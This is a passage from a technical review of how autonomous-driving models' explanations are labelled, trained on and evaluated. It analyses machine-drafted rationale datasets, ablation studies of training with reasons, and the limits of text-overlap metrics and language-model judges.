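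*Alpamayo-R1* describes 700,000 labelled video segments and puts the share that humans need to verify in such a project at around 10%, which would be about 70,000. Models such as GPT-5 drafted most of the rest. They receive the video at two frames per second, together with the car's recorded path, its speed and a list of its movements. The prompt instructs the model to look for causes only in the two seconds of history, which is about four frames, so a pedestrian's quick glance at the car could fall between them. For human annotators, the labelling tool marks off the later video.

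The numbers have since grown. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists 3.7 million causal reasons for its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and 3 million for each of the two models before it. The model card for the earlier of those two, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, lists 700,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 3 million. The public dataset has 1,728 human-verified reasons for training and 349 for validation.

A "human-verified" reason may not be human-written, since a person can verify a sentence that a machine drafted. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) calls the public labels "manually verified" without saying who drafted them. The self-driving company Motional also advertises "human verified reasoning" for the 20,000 unusual scenarios in its nuReasoning dataset, including explanations of why the alternatives were unsafe. Elsewhere Motional refers to a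 "human-model-in-the-loop pipeline", which could mean that people wrote the reasons or only approved them.

### A pipeline without human writers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no human writers for the reasons in *WorkDrive*, which covers driving through roadworks. In these scenes, general-purpose models tend to cite familiar things such as traffic lights and overlook the cones that close a lane. To counter this, the researchers used vision software to list the objects in each frame with their positions and rough distances, and gave the list to the model that drafts the reasons.

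The list depends on where the car went next. The software draws a corridor around the recorded future path, extending from 60 pixels on each side at the top of the image to 250 at the bottom, and labels every object that touches the ground inside it "on-path". The drafting model then works in four steps:

1. It receives the key frame, two earlier frames and three later ones, with the recorded path drawn in, and picks the driver's decision from a fixed list.
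2. It receives only the key frame and the two earlier frames, and picks the causes of that decision.
3. It combines the decision and the causes into a sentence, without seeing any images.
4. GPT-5.2 compares the result with frames from the whole clip and scores it from 0 to 10. The pipeline discards anything below 8.

Jiang and colleagues hide the later frames in the second step so the model cannot work backwards from the outcome. But the model already has the decision when it identifies causes, whereas NVIDIA's human annotators mark the causes first. The model also has the on-path list, which shows roughly where the car went.

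The corridor could identify the wrong object. If a barrier closes the right lane and the driver moves well to the left, the barrier may fall outside the corridor because the driver avoided it. A cone beside the new path would count as on-path, although it affected the decision less.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the trained model never receives the recorded path, so its predictions do not benefit from a leak. This is true of the predicted paths but not necessarily of the explanations, because the model learns to imitate reasons that someone who had seen only the earlier frames might not have given.

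### Where a model drafts and experts correct

In *Where, What, Why*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people edit machine-drafted explanations. The explanations cover why drivers look where they do, not why they brake or turn. The dataset has 69,980 frames drawn from four eye-tracking datasets. About two-thirds come from collections that recorded people's gaze in a laboratory, so those people were not driving the filmed car.

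The model Qwen-VL-Max drafted the reasons. It received each frame with a mask highlighting where the person had looked, plus notes on conditions such as the weather and, for ordinary driving, the car's speed. The prompt instructed it to imagine driving and to begin every reason with "To". Every draft therefore states a purpose, the kind of explanation readers rated most highly in the study by Gyevnar and colleagues. For footage of a developing accident, the prompt also included what the accident was and its cause, so the draft could attribute a glance to a danger the person had not yet recognised.

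Experts edited the drafts by deleting objects that the model had invented, adding important ones it had missed, and rewriting reasons that contradicted the scene. They also adjusted reasons to fit drivers' intuition and traffic law, which favours plausibility over accuracy. If someone looked at a billboard out of boredom, an editor following this rule would be tempted to supply a sensible driving reason. Zhou and colleagues print examples of corrected drafts but do not report how many drafts the experts changed or how often two experts agreed.

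### What changes when a machine writes first

A BDD-X reason is a person's view of why a driver acted. A machine's draft is a guess at what such a person would say, based on a few frames and what the model learned from other people's writing. The draft can still be right when the reason is visible in the scene, such as a stopped car ahead that explains braking. When the reason depends on the driver, as when the London instructor held back because his vehicle was large, the draft will tend to give the usual reason for that kind of scene.

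When 24 people judge the same pedestrian, a majority vote removes errors that only a few of them make. But one model can repeat the same error in thousands of labels, and adding more labels from that model would not correct it.

In *Alpamayo-R1*, a wrong label can affect training twice. The driving model first learns to imitate the labels. Later, a second model scores its new explanations partly by how well they match those labels, so repeating a wrong cause can earn a reward. The scoring model also sees the last image before the decision, so it may catch some errors. In WorkDrive, the drafting model and the judge, GPT-5.2, rely on the same object list. If the vision software wrongly lists a cone, the draft may cite it and the judge may treat the list as confirmation.

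Alpamayo 2 Super can now draft reasons for other developers' recordings. By default, it uses the path the car took. If that path wasn't recorded, NVIDIA suggests letting the model predict one and treating it as observed. The resulting reason would explain a manoeuvre that no driver made, and a smaller model trained on it would learn it as if it described real driving.

Human review should catch some of these errors. A reviewer checking a draft is doing the same job as a passenger checking a prediction, and can be measured the same way, by the shares of good and bad drafts they accept. None of these projects reports those rates. Reviewers can catch an invented object more easily than an omission, which they can find only by searching the whole scene. A fluent draft may also lead reviewers to accept a reason they would not have written themselves. To measure this, researchers could give the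 same clips to two groups of annotators, one with drafts and one without, and plant known errors in some of the drafts.

### Measured comparisons of human and machine labels

Two agreement figures measure how well a model judges machine-drafted reasons, not how closely machine labels match human ones. NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about machine-drafted reasons, and its answers matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. Jiang and colleagues had one person score 100 of their drafts, and that person and GPT-5.2 agreed on whether the draft passed in 92 cases. When most drafts pass, agreement is high even by chance. Two raters who each passed nine drafts in ten at random would agree 82% of the time.

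*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reasons written to the template scored 132.8% higher for causal quality than free-form ones, with GPT-5 as judge. Part of this gain comes from the scoring method, because the evaluation questions concern the decision and its causes, which the template requires and free text may omit.

The reasons themselves need checking, even when a model does well on the road or on recorded paths. Jiang and colleagues trained the same driving model on reasons from GPT-5.2 and from a weaker open model, Qwen3-VL. The average path error, about 11 pixels, differed by 0.57 pixels between the two, and by only 0.13 after a further stage of training. If the source of the reasons matters so little to the path, an accurate path is weak evidence that the reasons are true. No version of the model learned from human-written reasons.

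The only direct comparison comes from NVIDIA, which compared Alpamayo 2 Super's drafts with expert annotations on about 8,000 clips. An internal judge model gave the drafts a similarity score of 0.652, compared with 0.450 for drafts by Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA's post reports the same two scores for a separate test of answering questions about scenes, so one pair may be a mistake. Even if both are correct, 0.652 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two experts' reasons for the same clip would be. Kim and colleagues made that comparison for BDD-X, but NVIDIA does not report one.

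## Training comparisons with and without reasons

Researchers who collect reasons usually hope that training on them will improve a model's predictions. The obvious test is to train the same model twice on the same scenes, once with the reasons and once without, and compare the results on new scenes. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results. In several, the two versions also differ in something besides the reasons, or the reasons give away the answer.

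Reasons can enter training in several ways, the simplest being as a second output. At the crosswalk, the model must output "obstacle: person" as well as "stop", and training penalises mistakes in either. A model can also turn written reasons into vectors and learn to combine or match them with its encoding of the images. A driving VLA learns to write the reason before it plans the path, so the path can depend on the text.

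### A controller that never learned from the reasons

The model that Kim and colleagues built for BDD-X in 2018 used none of these arrangements. It has two parts, a controller that drives and a generator that writes. The controller takes the four latest video frames, divides the view into a grid of 240 cells, and describes each cell $i$ by a list of 64 numbers, $x_i$. It then gives each cell an attention weight $\alpha^c_i$. The weights sum to 1, and the controller predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum

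$$y=\sum_i \alpha^c_i\,x_i,$$

together with measurements such as the current speed. A cell with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. A cell with a large weight may have affected the driving, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have.

The generator receives the controller's two predictions and writes an action and a reason. To tie this text to the controller, Kim and colleagues tried two methods. In *strong alignment*, the generator reuses the controller's weighted sums, so it has exactly the same view of the road. In *weak alignment*, it has attention weights of its own, $\alpha^j_i$, and training adds a penalty when they differ from the controller's:

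$$\mathcal L_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\log\frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^j_{t,i}}.$$

Here $t$ counts the frames and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at the crosswalk the controller gives the white stripes a weight of 0.7, the woman 0.2 and the car ahead 0.1, while the generator gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda_a=1$, the penalty for that frame is about 1.09. If the generator's weights change to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.03. The penalty affects only the generator's attention weights, not the text it produces.

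Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it while they trained the generator. The annotators' reasons therefore could not change how the model drove, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether reasons improve driving. The generator's wording was closest to the annotators' when the controller was set to concentrate its attention on a few cells, but this setting raised the average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

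### Reasons as a second output

Xu and colleagues let the reasons influence the driving decision. Their network for BDD-OIA uses a ready-made detector to find the objects in an image, selects the ten that seem most relevant, and combines them with features of the whole scene. From this it answers yes or no for each of the four actions and each of the 21 listed reasons. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_A+\lambda\,\mathcal L_E,$$

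where $\mathcal L_A$ is the error on the actions and $\mathcal L_E$ the error on the reasons. With $\lambda=0$ the network ignores the reasons, and with $\lambda=1$ they count as much as the actions. Changing $\lambda$ leaves the architecture and the images alone, so this comparison isolates the reasons better than most.

Training with reasons improved the model's action predictions. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The overall F1 score for actions rose from 0.675 with $\lambda=0$ to 0.696, 0.709 and then 0.734 as $\lambda$ increased. The score for moving left improved by far the most, from 0.419 to 0.630. Scores rose by 0.066 for moving right, 0.046 for going forward and 0.023 for stopping.

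Xu and colleagues give two explanations: the reasons teach the network which object causes which action, and they prevent it from memorising the training images, which matters most for actions with few examples. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because BDD-OIA has nearly as few examples of moving right as of moving left. Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The score for going forward was 0.783, 0.819, 0.784 and 0.829 at the four settings, and Xu and colleagues publish no error ranges. The increase of 0.211 for moving left is less likely to be due to chance.

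The reasons may also have helped by repeating the action label. "No lane on the left" and "Obstacles on the left lane" explain why the car can't move left, so a network that learns to predict them is learning the action label again. The reasons also add information, such as where the obstacle is. The experiment can't show whether the repetition or the added information produced the gain.

Another result from Xu and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that reasons work by directing the network to the right objects. A version that used only whole-scene features, without selecting objects, predicted the reasons almost as well as the full network, with an F1 of 0.419 against 0.422. Network design also mattered at least as much as the reasons did. A standard image-recognition network trained with the reasons scored 0.601 on actions, while Xu and colleagues' own network scored 0.675 without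 them, though the standard network also received smaller images.

### A gain that depends on the measure

eP2P is the PSI model whose accuracy rose by about 1.4 points when Jing and colleagues added reasons. Its basic version predicted pedestrians' intent with 60.30% accuracy. Giving less weight to cases on which annotators disagreed raised this to 61.67%, and then adding the reasons raised it to 63.09%.

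They also report class-averaged accuracy, which is the accuracy on "crossing" cases and the accuracy on "not crossing" cases, averaged with equal weight. It hardly moved, from 62.39% to 62.53%. The two figures can only differ this much if the model got better on one class and worse on the other. Write $q$ for the share of test cases in the more common class, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the changes in accuracy on the common and the rare class. Then

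$$q\,\Delta_1+(1-q)\,\Delta_2=1.42,\qquad \tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)=0.14.$$

Accuracy on the rarer class must have fallen by more than 1.1 points, whatever the value of $q$. The published F1 scores suggest that $q$ is about 0.75. On that estimate, adding the reasons raised accuracy on the common class from about 61% to 64% and lowered it on the rarer class from about 64% to 61%. So the model mostly just gave the common answer more often. Always giving that answer would score about 75% on plain accuracy, well above any version of eP2P.

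It isn't clear which class is more common. This matters for safety because, if "crossing" is the rarer class, the model trained with reasons misses more of the people who are about to cross.

The reasons may not be responsible for the shift. Down-weighting the disputed cases, a step that involved no reasons, had already raised accuracy by 1.4 points and class-averaged accuracy by 0.1, almost exactly the same changes. The test set is also small, at about 39 videos (a fifth of 196), and the clips cut from each video overlap by 90%, so a single unusual pedestrian can account for many test cases. Jing and colleagues say they did not analyse statistical significance.

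In training, Jing and colleagues also sort the reasons only by whether the annotator agreed with the majority about the pedestrian's intent. A model could therefore benefit from the reasons by learning what "crossing" reasons have in common, without learning why annotators thought a particular pedestrian would cross.

### When the reason contains the answer

Khindkar and colleagues report a larger gain on PIE++. Their model, MINDREAD, predicts both a pedestrian's intent and the reasons for it. It predicted intent correctly 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best earlier method, but it also has a different architecture. When Khindkar and colleagues added a reason output to three older models, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. The rest of MINDREAD's 5.6-point gain may come from its architecture, or MINDREAD may benefit more from the reasons than the older models do. Training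 MINDREAD without reasons, with everything else unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

Even the smaller gain may have little to do with reasons. Because each reason in PIE++ belongs to only one intent label, a model that predicts "Waiting for the signal to turn red" has already predicted "crossing". For an image $x$, intent $Y$ and set of reasons $R$, the probability of the reasons can be split into two factors, and the training loss into two terms:

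$$-\log P(R\mid x)=-\log P(Y\mid x)-\log P(R\mid Y,x).$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss for predicting intent, and only the second concerns which reasons on the list apply. Adding a reason output therefore trains the model on the intent label a second time, and a researcher might get part of the same gain by giving the intent loss more weight. Models that combine reason text with images carry another risk, because the annotator's reason reveals the intent label if the model receives it during testing.

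Despite the overlap, the reasons can still be useful. "Waiting for vehicles to slow down" directs the model's attention to the traffic, which the word "crossing" does not. But comparing a model trained on intent alone with one trained on intent and reasons doesn't show how much of the gain came from that extra detail.

### Text written before the path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* made a more careful comparison because it included a model trained to describe its manoeuvre without giving a reason. All three models started from the same base and trained on the same scenes. One learned to output only a path. Another learned to generate short motion labels before the path, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", which software had derived from the recorded drive. The third learned to generate a full reason in the causal template before the path.

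Each model produced six paths per scene, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. These are the results in metres over six seconds:

| Test | Path only | Motion labels, then path | Reason, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
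| Ordinary scenes, small model, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Hard scenes, small model, route given | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The model that generated reasons had the lowest error in every row. Its advantage was largest in the hard scenes, where its error was 12 to 13% below that of the path-only model. Motion labels alone achieved about half of that improvement, and roughly 70% of it for the larger model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a manoeuvre before working out its details, which doesn't require a reason. In the first row, however, motion labels slightly increased the error.

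Writing a reason also gives the model more computation. The reason takes about 40 tokens, the short units of text that a language model generates one at a time. Generating them adds 70 milliseconds to a process that otherwise takes 29, and the model may use the extra steps for computation that the words don't describe.

Scoring only the closest of six paths may also favour the reasoning model. If it generates "yield to the pedestrian" in some attempts and "continue ahead" in others, its six paths will differ more, so one of them is more likely to be close to the recorded path. Comparing each model's single most likely path would remove this advantage and reflect the fact that a car can follow only one path.

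NVIDIA also let the models drive a simulated car through 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of them (±2 points), compared with 17% (±3 points) for the path-only model. It had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4% for the path-only model, which NVIDIA describes as a 25% reduction. That difference is less than one scenario, and the ranges overlap almost completely. The ranges also overlap almost completely for the distance driven between at-fault incidents, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. The simulated pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the test can't measure how well either model negotiates with someone at a crosswalk.

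A further experiment in *Alpamayo-R1* shows that a model's stated reasons can improve without its predicted path getting closer to the human driver's. After the initial training, NVIDIA rewarded a small model for reasons that another model judged to be good. The average score for its reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the error of its most likely path grew slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. Its reasoning-action consistency, or how often the path matched the stated manoeuvre, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, although close encounters also fell, from 6.9% to 5.8%. When NVIDIA rewarded consistency as well, the error dropped to 1.92 metres and the score for the reasons stayed at 4.5.

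### A model that plans as well without reasons

*More Than Meets the Eye* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found no planning benefit from training with reasons. The researchers built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes. GPT-4.1 drafted the reasons after seeing the path the car went on to take. The models trained on this dataset receive camera images and text giving the car's speed, its movements over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The researchers then removed one component at a time and retrained the models. The score in this table runs from 0 to 100 and compares the planned path with the recorded one over three seconds.

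| What the model trained with | Score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasons | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasons | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasons made no difference to the model's planning, and neither did removing the images as well. Only removing the motion and route data substantially worsened it. From this, Song and colleagues propose the *Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, which holds that current training methods teach a model to plan from the vehicle's recent motion, and that the reasoning it generates is a by-product with little influence on the planned path.

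In test scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the blind model scored 90.81, slightly higher than the 90.14 of the model with images and reasons. The human driver in the recording had presumably seen the pedestrian and was already braking or stopped. The blind model receives the car's motion data, so it can stay close to the recorded path for three seconds by continuing what the driver was doing. It would be of little use in a car that had to detect the pedestrian itself.

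Song and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a second language model, when they trained another model to reason before planning, and when they added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for accurate paths. The collision results were mixed. In simulated driving, the first model collided slightly less often with reasons than without them (2.15% against 2.55%). With the second language model, the version trained with images and reasons collided more often than the blind version (3.05% against 2.09%).

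Song and colleagues trained a model with reasons but no motion or route data, and it did badly. They did not train one on images alone, which would have been the most informative case. So the results show that reasons add nothing when the model can already extrapolate from its recent movement, but not whether reasons help when it can't. An images-only model might also have scored 54, or it might have scored 40, which would mean the reasons had helped.

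The short horizon also makes a benefit hard to detect. Over three seconds, the reasons in *Alpamayo-R1* reduced the small model's error by less than a centimetre in ordinary scenes and by only 2.5 centimetres in hard ones. Over six seconds, they reduced the error in hard scenes by about 13 centimetres. If reasons mainly help a model anticipate events several seconds away, the two sets of results may not conflict. Song and colleagues' score is also coarse, since any average error up to 8 metres counts as a pass, although the errors in metres give the same result.

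To support their hypothesis, Song and colleagues measured the share of attention that each part of the input received while the model wrote out its path. At the model's final layer, the motion and route data received 27%, the generated reasoning 19% and the images under 2%. The reasoning's share is low for text that is supposed to determine the path, but it isn't negligible. Attention is also weak evidence of influence, because a model can attend to something that has no effect on its output, as Kim and colleagues noted of their controller.

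Manalu and colleagues object to using comparisons between differently trained models to judge whether a model relies on its reasoning. A model that never learned to reason may plan just as well as one that did, even if the second relies on its reasoning. They add that Song and colleagues did not alter the reasoning of a fixed model, but *More Than Meets the Eye* does include one such test. Swapping the stated decision for an incompatible one barely changed the score.

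### Controls that would settle the matter

Better controls would show which part of a reason helps a model. In the most useful one, researchers would train the same model on the same scenes but shuffle the reasons, so that each scene is paired with a reason written for another.

| What the model learns alongside the true action or intent | If it does as well as with true reasons, the gain came from |
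|---|---|
| Reasons shuffled among all scenes | The extra task, which may prevent memorising |
| Reasons shuffled only among scenes with the same action or intent | Repetition of the label |
| A motion label such as "slow down" | Naming the manoeuvre |
| Meaningless text of the same length, written before the path | Extra computation |

For PIE++, the second row matters most. It swaps reasons between people with the same label, so a man waiting for a signal might get the reasons given for a woman waiting for fast traffic to pass. Both are still labelled "crossing" and the reasons still fit that label, but a model trained on them learns nothing reliable about why a particular person wants to cross. The content of the reasons mattered if the gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points disappears after the swap, but if the gain remains, the reasons only repeated the label.

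None of the published comparisons for BDD-OIA, eP2P, Alpamayo-R1 and DriveMind includes a control with shuffled reasons. NVIDIA's motion labels are the closest to such a control, and they already accounted for much of the gain.

Researchers would also need to train each version several times from different random starting points, since many of the reported gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. They should test on scenes where a model can't find the right action by continuing the car's recent motion, such as when a pedestrian steps out while the car is moving at a steady speed. For pedestrian intent, they should report accuracy separately for people who cross and people who don't, which would have made the shift in eP2P obvious.

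None of the training comparisons uses reasons given by the drivers themselves, so a null result for reasons written by onlookers or drafted by machines wouldn't rule out a benefit from drivers' own reasons.

### Why better predictions don't show that people can check them

Even if a well-controlled experiment found that reasons improve predictions, it would not show whether people can verify those predictions. In Xu and colleagues' network, a developer could delete the reason output after training without changing the predicted actions, so the whole gain in accuracy would remain with no explanation for anyone to read. The same is true of eP2P, whose intent predictor and reasoning module are separate. A driving VLA's path may depend on the text, but the text could guide the planner without anyone seeing it.

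A more accurate model can still leave people with more undetected errors. In the hypothetical example in the first section, a person accepted 60% of wrong predictions without explanations and 90% with them. At the accuracies reported for PIE++, the older method makes 180 errors in 1,000 predictions, and a person who sees no explanations would accept 108 of them. MINDREAD makes 124 errors, but if its explanations are as persuasive as those in the example, the person would accept about 112.

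## How the generated text is scored and rated

Most researchers compare the generated text with a rationale that a person wrote for the same scene, because a recording can confirm a prediction but doesn't contain the correct explanation. They either count shared words or have a language model judge whether the two agree. A few have asked people to rate the explanations.

### Counting shared words

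Suppose an annotator wrote of the woman at the crosswalk, "she will wait because her view of traffic is clear", and a model generates "she will wait because her view of traffic is blocked". Both sentences predict that she will wait, but the model's reason is evidence against that prediction, since someone who can't see the traffic may well step out in front of it.

BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation, barely registers the change. To compute it, a program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the generated text and finds the shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$, that also occur in the human text. It combines them as

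$$\text{BLEU-4}=b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is a penalty for being shorter than the human text, and equals 1 here. The two sentences share 9 of 10 single words, 8 of 9 pairs, 7 of 8 triples and 6 of 7 runs of four, so BLEU-4 is about 0.88 out of 1.

ROUGE instead measures how much of the human text reappears in the generated text. A common version uses the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, which gives 0.90. METEOR matches single words, including word stems and synonyms, and combines the share of generated words that match with the share of human words that match. It also gives about 0.90.

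The BLEU and ROUGE scores would have been the same if the model had kept the annotator's meaning by generating "good" instead of "blocked". The correct paraphrase "The woman noticed us and is letting our car pass" scores far lower than the sentence with "blocked", which reverses the meaning. The paraphrase gets 0.10 on ROUGE and zero on BLEU-4 because it shares only the word "is" with the annotator's sentence.

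CIDEr, the score that Kim and colleagues used to compare BDD-X annotators, gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. It would probably penalise "blocked" more heavily than BLEU does, but it would penalise an equally rare synonym just as much. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. Because it doesn't require exact matches, it helps with paraphrases. It helps less with reversals, because "clear" and "blocked" occur in similar contexts and every other word in the sentence matches.

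The same problem affects real answers about driving. For *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people write two reference answers to each of 500 questions about short driving videos, some about what the car should do and why. They then tested their model, which saw five frames of each video, against people who saw only one.

| | Person, one frame | Model, five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 81.8% | 60.8% |
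| BLEU | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| METEOR | 15.0 | 18.6 |
| CIDEr | 64.5 | 65.6 |

The model got higher scores than the people on all three overlap metrics, although the people were right much more often. This is probably because the model had trained on answers written in the same style as the reference answers. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in DriveLM, a model fine-tuned on driving questions, which got misleadingly high overlap scores because it had learned the expected answer format. The paper also reports that ROUGE can fail to reflect whether an answer names the key object.

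### Four models on PSI

Jing and colleagues used all five scores on PSI. They gave four general-purpose vision-language models an image and a standard prompt, asked each to predict the pedestrian's intent and explain it, and compared the explanations with the annotators' reasons.

| Model | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.0216 | 0.0272 | 0.1786 | 0.1891 | 0.8557 |
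| InternVL | 0.0230 | 0.0337 | 0.1829 | 0.1806 | 0.8548 |
| SmolVLM | 0.0227 | 0.0275 | 0.1797 | 0.1900 | 0.8558 |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 0.0194 | 0.0250 | 0.1935 | 0.1398 | 0.8625 |

The metrics rank the models differently. LLaMA is best on ROUGE and BERTScore and worst on the other three, while InternVL is best on CIDEr and BLEU-4 and worst on BERTScore. With the usual English settings, even unrelated sentences often get a BERTScore above 0.8 unless researchers rescale the results, so a score of 0.855 may mean little more than that both texts are in English.

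A CIDEr of 0.02 is extremely low. Kim and colleagues report CIDEr as a percentage, so it would be about 2 on their scale, where randomly paired BDD-X reasons scored 28 and their own generated explanations scored 62 to 70. The comparison is rough because CIDEr's word weights depend on the dataset and PSI's reasons are long, averaging about 250 characters. Kim and colleagues' generator was also trained on the annotators' sentences, unlike the four models on PSI. Much of the gap could therefore come from length and phrasing, and CIDEr can't show how much comes from bad reasons.

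Disagreement among the annotators makes the ranking even harder, because an explanation that resembles one annotator's reason may contradict another's. In the current version of PSI, average disagreement about intent stays below 20% in only 58% of scenes, and it exceeds 50% at some moment in more than 30% of scenes.

The score then depends on how researchers combine the annotators' reasons. In the earlier example, 14 annotators expect the woman to wait and 10 expect her to cross because she is looking at her phone. If only the majority's reasons serve as references, a model scores lower for mentioning the phone. If all 24 annotators' reasons are used, BLEU counts a run of words as a match when it occurs in any reference, so a model could score well by joining "she has seen the car" to "she is looking at her phone". CIDEr averages over the references, so it favours wording that suits most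 of them, which is often generic.

Scoring each annotator against the others would at least show how high a careful person can score. The models' 0.02 on CIDEr would be close to human performance if people averaged 0.03, but far below it if they averaged 0.9. Jing and colleagues don't publish a human score. Without one, and with such small gaps between scores, the table can't support a ranking.

Their examples are more informative than the scores. They gave several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a series of frames and the annotators' instructions. All the models had trouble identifying which way the pedestrian was walking. DeepSeek R1 often detected no pedestrian and based its explanation on general knowledge. GPT-4o's output mentioned that one pedestrian was "holding coffee", and Gemini's that another wore a light-coloured shirt. These details were accurate but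 irrelevant to whether the person would cross.

These failures would affect a passenger differently. A wrong walking direction is useful in a way, since anyone who looks up can see the mistake and start to doubt the prediction. The coffee is more of a problem, because a passenger who looks and finds the cup may conclude that the model has understood the scene. In another example, GPT-4o predicted that a pedestrian would cross because people near bus stops often cross informally. A passenger can confirm that there is a bus stop, but not that this pedestrian is about to cross.

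### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the generated answer and the human one and decides whether they agree in meaning. Marcu and colleagues trained a small one, Lingo-Judge, on answers that people had marked as right or wrong. It receives the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and outputs a probability that the model is correct. Because each question has two human answers, the final score is the higher of two results:

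$$S=\max_{j\in\{1,2\}}F(\text{model's answer},\ \text{human answer}_j).$$

Taking the maximum score is a sensible way to handle disagreement between annotators, since a model has to match only one acceptable answer and gains nothing by mixing them. But Lingo-Judge doesn't take the video as input, so if the model's answer includes a cyclist whom both annotators left out, Lingo-Judge can't check whether the cyclist exists.

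On new answers, Lingo-Judge matched people's marks 95% of the time. Marcu and colleagues also compared average scores for 17 models with average human ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order. The correlation was 0.95 for Lingo-Judge and 0.94 for GPT-4. The overlap scores had lower correlations, at 0.84 for BLEU, 0.85 for CIDEr and 0.88 for METEOR, but a developer could still use them to tell a poor model from a good one. However, a correlation between averages doesn't show that a score can pick out the bad explanation among ten from the same model.

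An automatic judge can rank models well and still give them inaccurate scores. People gave FUYU's answers an average of 17.7%, while Lingo-Judge gave them 45.4%. For LLaVA, the figures were 39.0% and 49.4%. Both ranked LLaVA higher, but its lead was 21 points in the human ratings and only 4 in Lingo-Judge's. Marcu and colleagues attribute FUYU's inflated score to its style, because a judge trained on short answers can give high marks to long wrong ones.

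Judges in newer benchmarks are mostly large general-purpose models, and their agreement with people depends on the question.

- *The correctness of an answer.* *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 between the judge DeepSeek-V3 and people on 100 responses. Kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If half the responses were correct, 0.96 would mean agreement on about 98 of them. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 because it did best on these same responses, so the figure may be slightly flattering.
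- *The driving decision and the reasoning.* In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed in 92% of 200 outputs on whether the stated decision matched the recorded drive. For a graded score of the reasoning, the rank correlation was 0.78. Each output had only one human score, so it is impossible to say whether two people would have agreed any better.
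- *Reasoning about what might have happened.* For *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), three researchers scored answers without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. They used the judge's own criteria, such as causal consistency and physical plausibility. Agreement in this design means that the judge applies the criteria as experts do. Whether an explanation that meets them would help a passenger is a separate matter.

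A judge can also distinguish cases that a similarity score does not. *Robusto-2* (2026) points out that two answers can have low similarity because they contradict each other or because they concern different things. Its judge therefore checks first whether two answers are comparable, and only then whether they agree.

Some of the labels on these scores are misleading. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) reproduces the full instructions given to the judge for DriveLMM-o1, a benchmark of driving reasoning. One of the judge's scores, "Faithfulness-Step", measures how well the reasoning steps "align with the ground truth", meaning a reference text. This is not faithfulness as defined in the first section, because a model could get full marks for text that had no influence on its driving. The overall score also averages in marks for traffic law and common sense, so an explanation that misses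 the pedestrian can regain some points by recommending caution.

### Answers about scenes the model cannot see

An answer can match the reference even if the model did not use the camera image. To find out how often this happens, Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, a set of about 20,500 questions and answers based on driving images, and tested 12 models on it. They asked the questions with normal images, with 15 kinds of damaged image, and with completely black images. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100 using detailed instructions.

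On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the images were black. The share that other models kept varied widely. "Prediction" here means predicting what other road users will do next, and "planning" means deciding what the car should do.

| Model | Prediction, normal images | Prediction, black images | Planning, normal images | Planning, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
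| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| DriveLM | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 61.0 |

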